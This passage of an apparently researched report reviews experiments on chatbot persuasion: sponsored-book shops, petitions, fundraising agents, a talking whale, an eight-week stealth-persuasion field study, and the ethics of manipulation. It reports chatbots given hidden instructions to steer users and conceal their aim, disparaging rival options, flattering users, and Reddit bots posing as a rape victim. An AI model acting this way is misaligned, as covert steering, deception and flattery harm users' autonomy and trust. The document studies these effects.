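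The shop had five versions. The first was an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. In the second, a chatbot put the sponsored book first in a row of five but described all five neutrally. In the other three, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to take the sponsored book. The third version did this without notifying shoppers. In the fourth, the researchers warned shoppers in advance and labeled the promoted books "Sponsored". In the fifth, the chatbot had extra instructions to hide what it was doing.

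| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book instead of taking $1 | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 33% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 30% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 38% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 39% | 35.1% |
| Chat with covert persuasion | 40.7% | 38% | 9.5% |

Switching from a search page to a chatbot did not by itself clearly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled it. The results did not clearly differ between the five models used to run the chatbots, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2.

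The warning and labels lowered the share by 5.7 percentage points, which chance could explain. The interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the result doesn't rule out a useful effect. The comparison is also a little weaker because the researchers ran the labelled and covert versions about two weeks after the other three, with new recruits. Even with labels, people chose sponsored books about twice as often as when the chatbot merely put them first. In some of the labelled conversations, the model presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

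The chatbot instructed to hide its persuasion did 20 points worse than the one without that instruction, but still did much better than placement alone.

### A dollar or the book

After choosing a book, shoppers could keep it or swap it for a dollar. In a pilot that offered two dollars, almost everyone took the money. With one dollar, between 30% and 39% kept the book, and no two versions differed clearly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots really convinced people, because people pushed into a choice they didn't want should have been more willing to give it up.

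That may be too generous. In every version, most people preferred a dollar to a book that cost several times as much, so few can have been very attached to their choice. A simpler reason the persuaded shoppers didn't regret theirs is that the software had picked the sponsored book at random from a handful of close matches, so a reader who wanted one mystery and left with another hadn't lost much. A real sponsor might pay to promote a worse or more expensive book, and this experiment can't show how people would feel about that.

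The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books had been sponsored, and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion versions, or roughly one in eight of those who had kept a book. It fell by 3 points in the chat with placement only and by 1 point with the search page, where chance could explain the change. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels, so learning the details seems to have bothered even those who already knew that the chatbot was promoting something.

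### Who noticed

Only 22% of shoppers who talked to the undisguised persuader said afterwards that they had noticed any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured (80%). With the covert version, 15% reported noticing any bias. The detection score in the table gives zero to shoppers who noticed no bias and scores the rest on how many of the books they named were actually sponsored.

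The low score in the labelled version is odd, since the answer was on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but did not connect them with how the chatbot argued. The wording may also have misled shoppers, because the question was about bias or steering, and someone who had been fairly warned might not call the result bias.

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) similarly found that people can miss advertising in a chatbot's answers. In an experiment with 179 people, a chatbot worked personalised ads into its answers, and 49% noticed no ads even when the answers carried a disclosure. People tended to notice the products but didn't necessarily think of them as advertising. They found answers with undisclosed ads more credible and helpful than ordinary answers, but found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive when the ads were disclosed.

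### Faint praise for the other books

To find out which tactics the models had chosen, Salvi and colleagues defined six ways of promoting a book and five ways of disparaging one. Three language models labelled every book description, and a tactic counted only if all three found it. Their labels agreed well with those of two human readers.

The table lists the six main tactics. The middle column gives the difference between how often the chatbot used each tactic on sponsored books and on other books when it persuaded without labels or concealment. The last column uses data from all three persuasion versions to estimate how much more likely a shopper was to choose a sponsored book if the chatbot used the tactic completely one-sidedly instead of evenly.

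| Tactic | Gap in use (points) | Association with choosing a sponsored book (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language | 96, for sponsored books | None clear |
| Link to the shopper's own tastes | 65, for sponsored books | 11.8 |
| Plausible praise that nobody could check in the catalogue | 43, for sponsored books | None clear |
| Social proof | 33, for sponsored books | None clear |
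| Caveats and warnings | 55, for the other books | 20.9 |
| Flat, minimal description | 42, for the other books | 18.9 |

The two tactics most closely associated with success were both applied to the rival books. In an invented example, a chatbot might describe the sponsored novel as a gripping mystery, perfect for someone who loves unreliable narrators, and then list "a detective story set in Leeds" and "a well-known thriller, though some readers find it slow". The descriptions of the other two books are true but give the shopper no reason to want them. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

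These are associations, and what the shopper said could explain them. If a shopper says she can't stand long novels, the chatbot has a reason to warn her about them, but she wouldn't have chosen one anyway. The results for praise are also hard to interpret, because nearly every conversation contained superlatives for the sponsored book. There were almost no conversations without superlatives for comparison, so the superlatives may have worked wherever they were used without the results showing it.

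The covert version comes closer to an experiment, because the researchers, not the shoppers, caused the change in tactics. When the chatbot was told to hide its purpose, the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, the gap in personal appeals halved, and far fewer people chose a sponsored book. Several tactics weakened at once, so we can't tell which one mattered. A study could test the effect of flat descriptions by keeping the pitch for the sponsored book the same and randomly assigning the chatbot to describe the rivals warmly or flatly.

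Social proof was common here but was not clearly associated with what people chose, much as the norms prompt added nothing in the British political experiments. Facts seem to have mattered less than in politics. The models described sponsored books in a slightly less analytical style than the other books, perhaps because there is little evidence to offer about whether someone will enjoy a novel.

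### Other experiments on steering

In an earlier study, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), 528 people in Britain spent up to ten minutes asking a GPT-4 assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. They then said which one they would buy, though nobody bought anything. The assistant had a hidden instruction to favour one novel, chosen at random, without lying.

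In one conversation, the customer liked fantasy and crime, while the assistant had to sell *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic love story. The assistant admitted that *Kafka on the Shore*, with its talking cats, was closer to fantasy. It then said that reading outside one's usual genres is always exciting. When the customer agreed, the assistant praised their adventurous spirit and used their answer to justify recommending *Norwegian Wood* against their stated taste.

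Reversing the assistant's instruction changed the choice of about 36% of customers. Werner and colleagues compared an assistant that pushed customers one way with one that pushed them the other way, without a neutral assistant, so this figure measures something different from the 34-point gap between persuasion and placement in the larger experiment. If a neutral assistant would have produced a result halfway between the two, each push changed the choice of about 18% of customers.

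Far more people (61%) noticed the steering than in the larger experiment. It was easier to notice because the instructions said that the assistant worked for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, there were only two books to watch, and a correct answer about the steering earned a bonus. The assistant still influenced those who noticed, although perhaps a little less than the rest.

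In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could steer people towards options that were plainly bad for them. Their 233 participants considered imaginary purchases or personal problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones, such as paying for far more than they needed or blaming themselves for a conflict. They rated the options before and after talking to one of three agents. The first tried to help, the second secretly aimed to promote a harmful option, and the third had the same aim plus a list of established psychological tactics, from charm to guilt trips.

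For purchases, people shifted towards a harmful option in about 61% of cases with the agent that had only a hidden aim and 60% with the agent that also had a list of tactics. The figure for the helpful agent is 28% in the paper's results and 36% in its abstract. For personal problems, the share was 42% with each of the agents with a hidden aim and 13% with the helpful agent. So the tactics had no detectable effect on people's choices beyond that of the hidden aim. They did make people more suspicious in the purchase scenarios, where 29% of those who met the agent with the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% for the agent that had only the aim.

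The difference in people's choices between the helpful and the manipulative agents overstates the effect of manipulation. The helpful agent moved many people to the best option, so part of the difference comes from its good advice. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people may take less care with money they aren't really spending.

### Signing a petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade people to sign real petitions with their name and email address, a bigger commitment than choosing between two books. They ran two experiments with 14,779 people in Britain, in September 2025 and March 2026. The petitions covered subjects such as protecting trees, ending the suffering of mother pigs and opposing facial recognition. A signature counted only if the person completed every step of the form, including agreeing to receive updates from the organisation.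 The conversations lasted about seven minutes, and the control group chatted about something unrelated, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

The persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Other actions changed less. In the first experiment, people gave eight pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money raised in the study with that organisation when they could redirect it to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The effect was weakest on the most tedious task, in which people could click up to 100 times to earn the organisation three pence a click. The persuasive conversations added only 2.3 clicks, and this difference was no longer clear when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

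The effect on signatures includes more than the effect of the arguments. People in the persuasion groups had spent several minutes thinking about the petition, and a chatbot had asked them to sign it, while the control group had discussed something else. A request without a reason, like asking to use the photocopier without explaining why, might have produced some of the extra signatures. Neither experiment tested such a request.

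### Opinions and signatures

Chatbots that were better at changing opinions were not noticeably better at collecting signatures. In their first experiment, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues combined five models with three types of prompt and calculated how much each of the 15 combinations raised support for the petition and signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05. It was 0.18 across the eight strategy prompts in the second experiment.

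This result means that knowing which prompt produced the most agreement wouldn't have helped a campaign guess which prompt would produce the most signatures. Because the result compares chatbots rather than people, supporters of a petition may still be more likely to sign it than opponents.

However, the correlations are very uncertain because there are so few data points. By a rough calculation, the first could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55 and the second from −0.6 to 0.8. Each prompt's effect on signing is also uncertain by a few percentage points, which would make any real link look weaker. So the experiments give no evidence that the two effects go together, but they can't rule out a moderate link.

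The results for the information prompt, which had worked best in the British study of political opinions, point the same way. In the first petition experiment, prompts of this kind raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but signing rose by about the same amount with either (12 and 13 points). In the second, it was among the best prompts for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for signatures:

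| Strategy prompt | Increase in signing (points) |
|---|---|
| Choose freely among all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Help the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Lead the person through a series of growing commitments | 20.6 |
| Four others, including emotion and the impact of one person's action | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Give facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Even the worst prompt had a large effect, and the best and worst differed by only 7.5 points. The choice of strategy mattered much more for opinions, where some prompts had no clear effect. Facts about an issue are only one kind of justification. One of the four prompts in the middle of the range was an instruction to explain what a single person's action achieves, which is closer to a justification like "fifty cents buys an exercise book and two pencils".

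These experiments don't show how examples or social proof affect signing, because none of the eight prompts was about norms and the nearest to storytelling was the emotional one. They do give a reason for caution about the earlier comparisons. Storytelling added nothing to a plain instruction when researchers measured opinions, but it might do better or worse when they count signatures.

### Doubters and supporters

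The effects on opinions and on signing may not match because they occur in different people. Political scientists distinguish persuasion, narrowly defined as winning over people who disagree, from mobilisation, which is getting people who already agree to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues split their participants by initial support for the petition. The effect on opinions was concentrated among people who hadn't supported it, and the effect on signing was concentrated among those who had. They checked that this wasn't just because supporters had little room to move up the rating scale.

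Suppose the Village Schools Fund's chatbot talks to 100 people who doubt that foreign charities do any good and 100 who admire the fund but have never given it anything. With one prompt, the chatbot presents facts about school attendance. The doubters' opinion of the fund rises by ten points out of 100, but they don't donate, and the facts don't change the admirers' minds. With another prompt, the chatbot says that the donation page is open and giving takes twenty seconds. Nobody's opinion changes, but 20 of the admirers give. The first prompt would do better in a study that measured only opinions, even though the second raised more money.

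In this example, the reason failed with the admirers only because they didn't need evidence that the schools were good. The plan-making prompt may have done well with signatures because it addressed obstacles such as procrastination, although the researchers didn't test this. The difference between the two groups was an exploratory finding, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, a campaign that wants votes from its opponents and one that wants its own supporters to turn out should not expect the same chatbot to suit both.

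### The gloomy fundraiser

People's opinions of a chatbot may also be a poor guide to their behaviour. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in Britain and the European Union talk for three minutes to one of eight fundraising agents for an invented wildlife charity. The agents, all built on GPT-4o, were optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational, in every combination. Participants then decided how much of an imaginary ten euros to give.

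Donations did not differ clearly between the eight agents. When the researchers grouped the agents by outlook, the pessimistic ones tended to raise more, but the result was borderline significant and outlook explained only about 1% of the variation in donations. People nevertheless found the pessimistic agents less trustworthy and less competent, and felt worse after talking to them.

This is puzzling because individuals who trusted their agent more also gave more, by about a euro for each extra point of trust. But they rated the agent after deciding on their gift, and someone who has just given away eight euros has a reason to think well of the agent that asked for it. Genç and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that gloomy agents raise money because people give to feel better. People in better moods gave more, which seems to count against this explanation, unless giving had improved their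 mood.

Comparing emotional and rational agents is close to comparing examples and evidence, since the researchers told the emotional agents to use personal stories and the rational ones to use statistics. People judged the rational agents more competent, but the two kinds raised similar amounts. This is a weak test of stories against statistics because the prompts also changed the agents' vocabulary, the models made up both the stories and the figures, and in a separate check fewer than half of the people who met a pessimistic, rational agent recognised it as rational. The ten euros were also hypothetical, so the result doesn't show how the agents would affect real donations.

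### A talking whale

The agents in the experiments above communicated in writing, but *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested agents with a face and a voice. The study randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainable consumption with one of four animated characters, to type to an ordinary chatbot, or to have no conversation. The characters were a beluga whale, imitations of the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. All five agents had the same facts about packaging. Before and after the conversation, participants chose one product from each of four pairs. The products in each pair had the same price, but one had less packaging.

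People who talked to any of the characters chose 0.4 to 0.6 more low-packaging products, out of four, than people who had no conversation. The text chatbot made no difference. The unnamed woman had more effect than the text chatbot, although the two had similar instructions and neither was famous, so the advantage didn't depend on celebrity. It could have come from her face, her voice or the fact that people spoke instead of typing, because the experiment changed all three together.

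The task was easy to influence because it was a simulation with no purchases and came straight after a conversation about packaging. Even people who had no conversation chose 0.57 more low-packaging products the second time, presumably because they had worked out what the pairs were about. The characters had no detectable effect on how much of a bonus people pledged to a climate cause or on their willingness to share climate information, so an effect on one kind of choice again did not extend to another.

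Of the four characters, the whale came closest to serving as an example. It spoke in the first person about changes to its Arctic home and what they meant for its pod, and it was the only character that clearly improved people's environmental attitudes. Half of the participants returned about two months later and chose products before talking to an agent again. Only those assigned to the whale clearly differed from people who had never talked to an agent, choosing 0.66 more low-packaging products.

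Participants could have another session with the same character during the two months, so this isn't quite evidence that the effect of one conversation lasted that long. The whale also wasn't clearly better than the other three characters when the researchers compared them directly. One person who had talked to the whale wrote that they now thought about refilling whenever they bought something. But people who had talked to the unnamed woman and the imitation of Emma Watson also mentioned refilling, so the whale's story may not have been what that person remembered.

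## What happens in ordinary use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers paid people to discuss a subject they hadn't chosen with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. In ordinary use, someone asks a chatbot why so many people now avoid gluten, or how to cope with anxiety at night, and nobody has told it to persuade them. Its normal answers might still be persuasive, or a company might secretly add an instruction that makes them so.

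### Techniques in everyday advice

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) audited everyday advice for persuasive techniques. They took 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, covering marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and turned each into a one-sentence question. A language model then played the user in one of 15 styles, such as arguing back or venting, while one of five models gave advice. The team ran each of the 3,000 combinations twice, once with a minimal instruction to the adviser and once with an instruction to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 simulated conversations.

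Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five advisers, also labelled every reply, including its own, with up to three techniques from a list of 40. It found at least one technique in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies that the advisers wrote without an instruction to persuade. Logical appeal was the most common, appearing in 68.9% of replies. Encouragement was also common in mental health conversations (53%).

The researchers also labelled 372 popular comments by people on the same Reddit posts. Only 63% used any technique, and 22.6% used a logical appeal. People appealed to negative emotions 10 percentage points more often than the models did, and used testimonials from ordinary people 8 points more often. In this report's terms, people used more examples than the models, which relied on justifications.

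The figure of almost 100% depends heavily on what counts as persuasion. The labelling instructions treat a model answer explaining how nicotine patches reduce cravings as a logical appeal. By that standard, almost any explanation a chatbot gives counts as persuasion. The share of logical appeals reached 82% in one of the four Reddit sections, which exists for people who want explanations. A chatbot could avoid the label by giving advice without reasons, but the advice would be worse.

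The comparison with people has problems too. The chatbots tended to write long replies, which have more room for a technique than short comments do. The labels were also rough. Only 58% of those on chatbot replies matched a label chosen by either of two expert annotators. The gap in logical appeals is probably too large for labelling errors to explain, but they might explain the 8-point gap in testimonials.

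The conversations involved no real users, and Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that finding a technique in a message doesn't show that the message persuades. They measured how chatbots usually write and found that chatbots mostly give reasons. An audit of persuasion would need questions with two reasonable answers, to see whether a chatbot favours one and keeps arguing for it after the user disagrees.

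*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) tests more directly when models start persuading without being told to. Adjusting a model's internal activity to strengthen particular personality traits did not reliably make it do so, but training it on examples of those traits did. Training on persuasive conversations about harmless topics could also make a model more inclined to persuade people about controversial and harmful ones. A company that trains a chatbot to sell kitchenware might therefore unintentionally change how the chatbot talks about politics.

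### A chatbot with no assigned opinion

A chatbot can change people's opinions even when nobody has told it to take a side. For *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people in Britain rate whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the model to hold one of the two positions if it could be defended, or gave it no position. They never told it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their views without talking to a chatbot.

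Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model was assigned that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it was assigned that one. When it had no assigned position, they moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". This is equivalent to 3.7 points on a 100-point scale, less than half the average effect in the British political experiments, in which the models were trying to persuade.

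The model also argued better for one side. It introduced new facts or examples in 98% of conversations when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and in 88% when it argued that feminism had gone too far. When it argued the "too far" side, it responded to the reasons of 92% of the people who already agreed with it, but only 25% of those who disagreed. When it didn't respond to someone's reasons, it tended to hedge or change the subject.

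Frantzi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o leaned towards feminism because of its training. They accept that good arguments for the other side may be harder to find, and that people may have wanted to sound progressive. Testing a second topic, on which the socially approved answer was less obvious, would help separate these explanations.

The chatbot flattered people or avoided challenging them in about nine conversations out of ten. People rated it as more persuasive in those conversations, but their opinions didn't shift any more than in the others. This is only weak evidence that flattery doesn't persuade, because only about 40 conversations lacked this behavior, and the estimate is compatible with a difference of nearly half a point in either direction. The experiment also can't show whether speech persuades people better than text, because no participants typed.

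These participants still had to discuss feminism because a researcher had asked them to, so their conversations don't show how often people raise such subjects when they choose their own.

### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including some about baseball. A company could try to influence its users more discreetly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well that would work.

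They built their own chatbot service, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People used it for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

- The stealth group (1,422 people) had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions.
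- The control group (1,106 people) had the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The third group (632 people) also had the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

The hidden instruction told the model to wait for a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, and then add a sentence or two for or against basic income. The model could do this at most once per conversation. The researchers paid each participant four dollars for every week with at least ten conversations, on any topic.

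| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden persuasion. The hidden persuasion may have had no effect, since its interval runs from zero to 0.069 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues call the effect statistically significant based on a preregistered one-sided test, which can detect only movement in the intended direction. The seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no clear effect in any week and no sign of one building up.

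The timing of the questions favours the open conversation, because people answered them immediately afterwards, whereas someone in the stealth group might have last read about basic income weeks earlier. The team had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 lasted. In the British study, roughly 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the same share lasted here, the open conversation would still have an effect of about 0.14, four times that of the hidden persuasion.

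### Why so few openings arose

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it relates to everyday subjects such as work, money and automation. Even so, the chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the group had never seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 40% had still not seen a mention, and only 44% had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued the side it had been given.

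Other political subjects would have offered even fewer chances. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the service, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%.

The rarity of the hidden arguments is only part of the explanation. Velez and colleagues estimate that these arguments shifted the opinions of the people who received them by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions changed no more. The arguments were also short. Sentences naming basic income typically totaled 54 words in a hidden attempt, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

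Some of the effect may have faded before the final survey. Among people who had a suitable opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect of being in the stealth group was 0.099. These people may have differed from the rest in other ways, because they fell into this category through their own choice of subject.

An earlier test on the same service suggests that hidden persuasion works better when people are already discussing the subject. The researchers paid participants to talk about social media with the chatbot. A random half talked to a version with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the rest got a balanced account. The biased version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after about nine weeks, and the last figure could be due to chance.

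A general-purpose assistant with a hidden instruction to promote the Village Schools Fund would probably raise little money, because few people ask it about charities. A chatbot that people open to choose a charity would have a chance to promote the fund in every conversation. Similarly, the book-selling chatbots' covert promotion worked on shoppers who had all asked for a recommendation.

Hidden persuasion also has a downside for the company. The stealth group was slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't clearly use it less during the experiment, but they were paid to use it.

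### Months of conversation

Eight weeks may be too short for a chatbot to gain much influence over someone. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, people in every group changed over successive sessions: they found the chatbot more competent and useful, felt closer to it, and told it more about themselves. The study can't show whether feeling closer led people to disclose more. Either change could make people easier to persuade, though knowing more about people added very little to persuasion in the British political experiments.

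*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people who shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. If that also happens outside experiments, the openings that were rare in the field experiment could become more common.

Evidence on how long the influence lasts is mixed. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short discussions made people judge breaches of moral norms more leniently or more strictly, depending on the chatbot's aim, and that the effects were somewhat larger two weeks later. Most of the political effects described earlier shrank over time. The difference may arise because people rehearse moral judgments in daily life more than opinions on policy, but the studies differ in too many ways to test that.

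One large public set of repeated conversations, *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), is probably less useful for this purpose than it looks. It contains 3,080 conversations from 770 Italian adults, who each discussed climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation with the same model once a week for four weeks. After every session, they reported how far their opinion had changed and how they would divide an imaginary 100 euros between themselves and a charity.

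The researchers required ten turns per conversation, encouraged people to challenge the model, and told the model to point out fallacies and never let the user change the subject. Few people use a chatbot for this kind of debate. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 71% are missing from the final dataset, mostly because they didn't complete all four sessions. Those who stayed may have enjoyed arguing with a chatbot more than those who left. Everyone also discussed an assigned topic with a model, so the data show how people's answers changed over four weeks but not what they would have said without the conversations.

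### How far the laboratory results carry

Researchers and commentators disagree about what these findings mean for persuasion outside experiments. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, saying that people's willingness to keep up demanding political discussions outside a survey is a "critical bottleneck".

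Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues suggest that few people start such discussions. In the last week of September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. Requests for advice on how to vote made up 0.01%. At the 0.5% rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would discuss elections or voting about once every 20 weeks on average.

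In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) concludes that success in experiments has not carried over to the real world. Tadepalli calls experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention and may not hold their opinions strongly. Part of the evidence comes from the midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending but lost heavily, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

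This is weak evidence about chatbots, because viewers can't discuss their doubts with an advert, even one made with AI. Elections also depend on many other things, and a polling error of four points could easily hide a small effect of AI.

Tadepalli, writing about campaign chatbots, cites one campaign that reported replies from only 1.7% of the voters it texted. If it texted 100,000 people, 1,700 would reply. If each of them then had a conversation as effective as the open one about basic income, which raised support by 21 points, the campaign would gain about 360 supporters, or 0.36% of the people it texted. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores that the effect fades and that most people who reply don't stay for long.

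Such a small gain could still be worth paying for. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. If that is right, chatbots cut the cost of persuading a voter by a quarter to a half, which gives campaigns a reason to use them even if no single conversation changes an election.

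Others think the real-world evidence is too limited to be reassuring. Tadepalli points out that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained a real audience. But OpenAI could report only the operations it had found, and a successful one might be better hidden. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) also warns that published studies lag behind the newest models and may not bring out everything a model can do.

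Linch's main example is a covert experiment on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Researchers from Zurich used anonymous accounts to post comments written by GPT-4o, and some of the accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The accounts were apparently better at changing people's minds than 98% of the forum's users. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated arguments of the same kind, and GPT-4o ranked above about 78% of people.

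The two percentages measure different things, so the gap doesn't show how much the laboratory test missed. The Reddit accounts also told lies that most researchers would forbid. Linch considers this more realistic, because someone running a harmful campaign would lie too. However, everyone who posted on the forum had asked for arguments, so the accounts didn't have to work to get their attention. Linch still gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability is between a typical person's and a typical professional's.

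The field experiment can't settle the dispute alone, since it tested one policy with one cautious instruction. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues, where people's opinions are firmer. But they didn't train their models to be persuasive or feed them biased sources, and a company that did might have larger effects.

A company could also slant its chatbot's answers on politics in general. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up 5.75% of conversations in the Anthropic figures, so a general slant could affect many more conversations than a slant on a single policy. The feminism experiment suggests that a slant can change opinions without any instruction to persuade. Velez and colleagues reply that outsiders could detect a slant across many topics more easily, because they could ask the chatbot the same questions repeatedly and compare its answers.

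An older essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, agrees with the sceptics that short conversations with strangers are unlikely to change what people do in important ways, since people who were so easily swayed would have fared badly in human evolution. But friends and partners probably influence people far more than any campaign does, because they spend so much time with them. An AI could have a similar influence without being unusually persuasive if people spent enough time with it. The field experiment hardly tests this, because its chatbot argued its side in an average of only 1.2 conversations per person over eight weeks. Someone who talks to an AI companion every evening could hear its opinions more often than that in a week.

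## When persuasion by example and reason becomes manipulation

We can't tell whether a chatbot treats people fairly from how many minds it changes. The Village Schools Fund might persuade many people with an accurate account of what fifty cents buys, and hardly anyone with a made-up donor, but the made-up donor would still be a lie. To judge a persuasive agent, we also have to look at how its messages persuade people.

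### What makes influence manipulative

El-Sayed and colleagues call a chatbot's output rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call it manipulative if it exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves. They acknowledge that the two often occur together. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and also shame a client about their body.

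The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that philosophers haven't settled on one definition of manipulation. Some define it as hidden influence, which works because people don't notice it. This fits the chatbots that secretly promoted sponsored books, but not nagging or peer pressure, which are hard to miss. Others define it as trickery that gives people false beliefs, misplaced emotions or bad reasons, which covers a made-up donor but not nagging. Still others include pressure that stops short of force, as when a doctor lets a patient see that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. Anne Barnhill, a philosopher the encyclopedia cites, argues that for many practical purposes we don't need to agree on a definition. We can identify the feature of a message that people object to and ask whether it is a problem.

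An appeal to emotion isn't always manipulative. Few people would call graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body manipulative, even though they may tell smokers nothing new. The philosopher Robert Noggle suggests asking whether the emotion suits the situation. Sympathy for children without a school is appropriate if the children exist and the fund can help them, but it is inappropriate to make a survey-taker feel that a child will go uneducated because of fifty cents.

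Many definitions also assume that a manipulator has intentions, which a chatbot may lack. The encyclopedia describes software that tries out many messages and keeps those that produce the most purchases or votes. The software could end up with messages that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One solution is to hold the designers responsible if they took too little care to prevent this. If the fund told a model only to raise as much money as possible and the model began making people feel guilty, the fund would be at fault even though nobody there had planned it.

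### Harm from the method and harm from the result

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish outcome harm, which results from what people are persuaded of, from process harm, the damage manipulation does to their ability to make their own decisions. Sound arguments can still lead to outcome harm. A chatbot might give someone good reasons to eat a healthier diet, and that person might go on to develop an eating disorder. Manipulation causes process harm even when the outcome is good. If a made-up donor persuades a survey-taker to give fifty cents, a child gets an exercise book, but the survey-taker has based the decision on something false. Company rules that ban harmful content, such as encouragement to self-harm, would not prevent this kind of manipulation.

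In this account, rational persuasion does no process harm, but only if the listener can follow the reasons. Sound arguments in a language or jargon the listener doesn't understand don't qualify. Arguments that come too fast or in too great a number might not qualify either. In the contests with debaters, the AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and prompting models for more facts had earlier made them less accurate. A listener could check any one of those claims, but not all 37 in a quarter of an hour.

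### Stories from a life nobody lived

Any personal story that a chatbot tells as its own is false, even if it was true of the person who first typed it, as Jessie's may have been. The Village Schools Fund could honestly use such a story by saying whose it is ("One of our donors, Daniel, told us..."), or use fiction by asking the survey-taker to imagine a girl whose village has no school. The imagined girl might help someone picture the problem, but she wouldn't be evidence that the fund's schools work.

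A false identity does the most damage when the argument depends on it. A chatbot that claims to be a nurse who has watched unvaccinated patients die is offering evidence that doesn't exist. The results of a vaccine trial, by contrast, are the same evidence whoever presents them.

A true story can mislead too. Suppose Grace exists and is training as a nurse, but most of her classmates left school at eleven. Everything the chatbot says about her is accurate, yet survey-takers will probably think too highly of the schools, just as readers who saw only failing farms overestimated how many farms were failing. The fund could choose a more typical pupil or say how unusual Grace is.

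### Real and invented crowds
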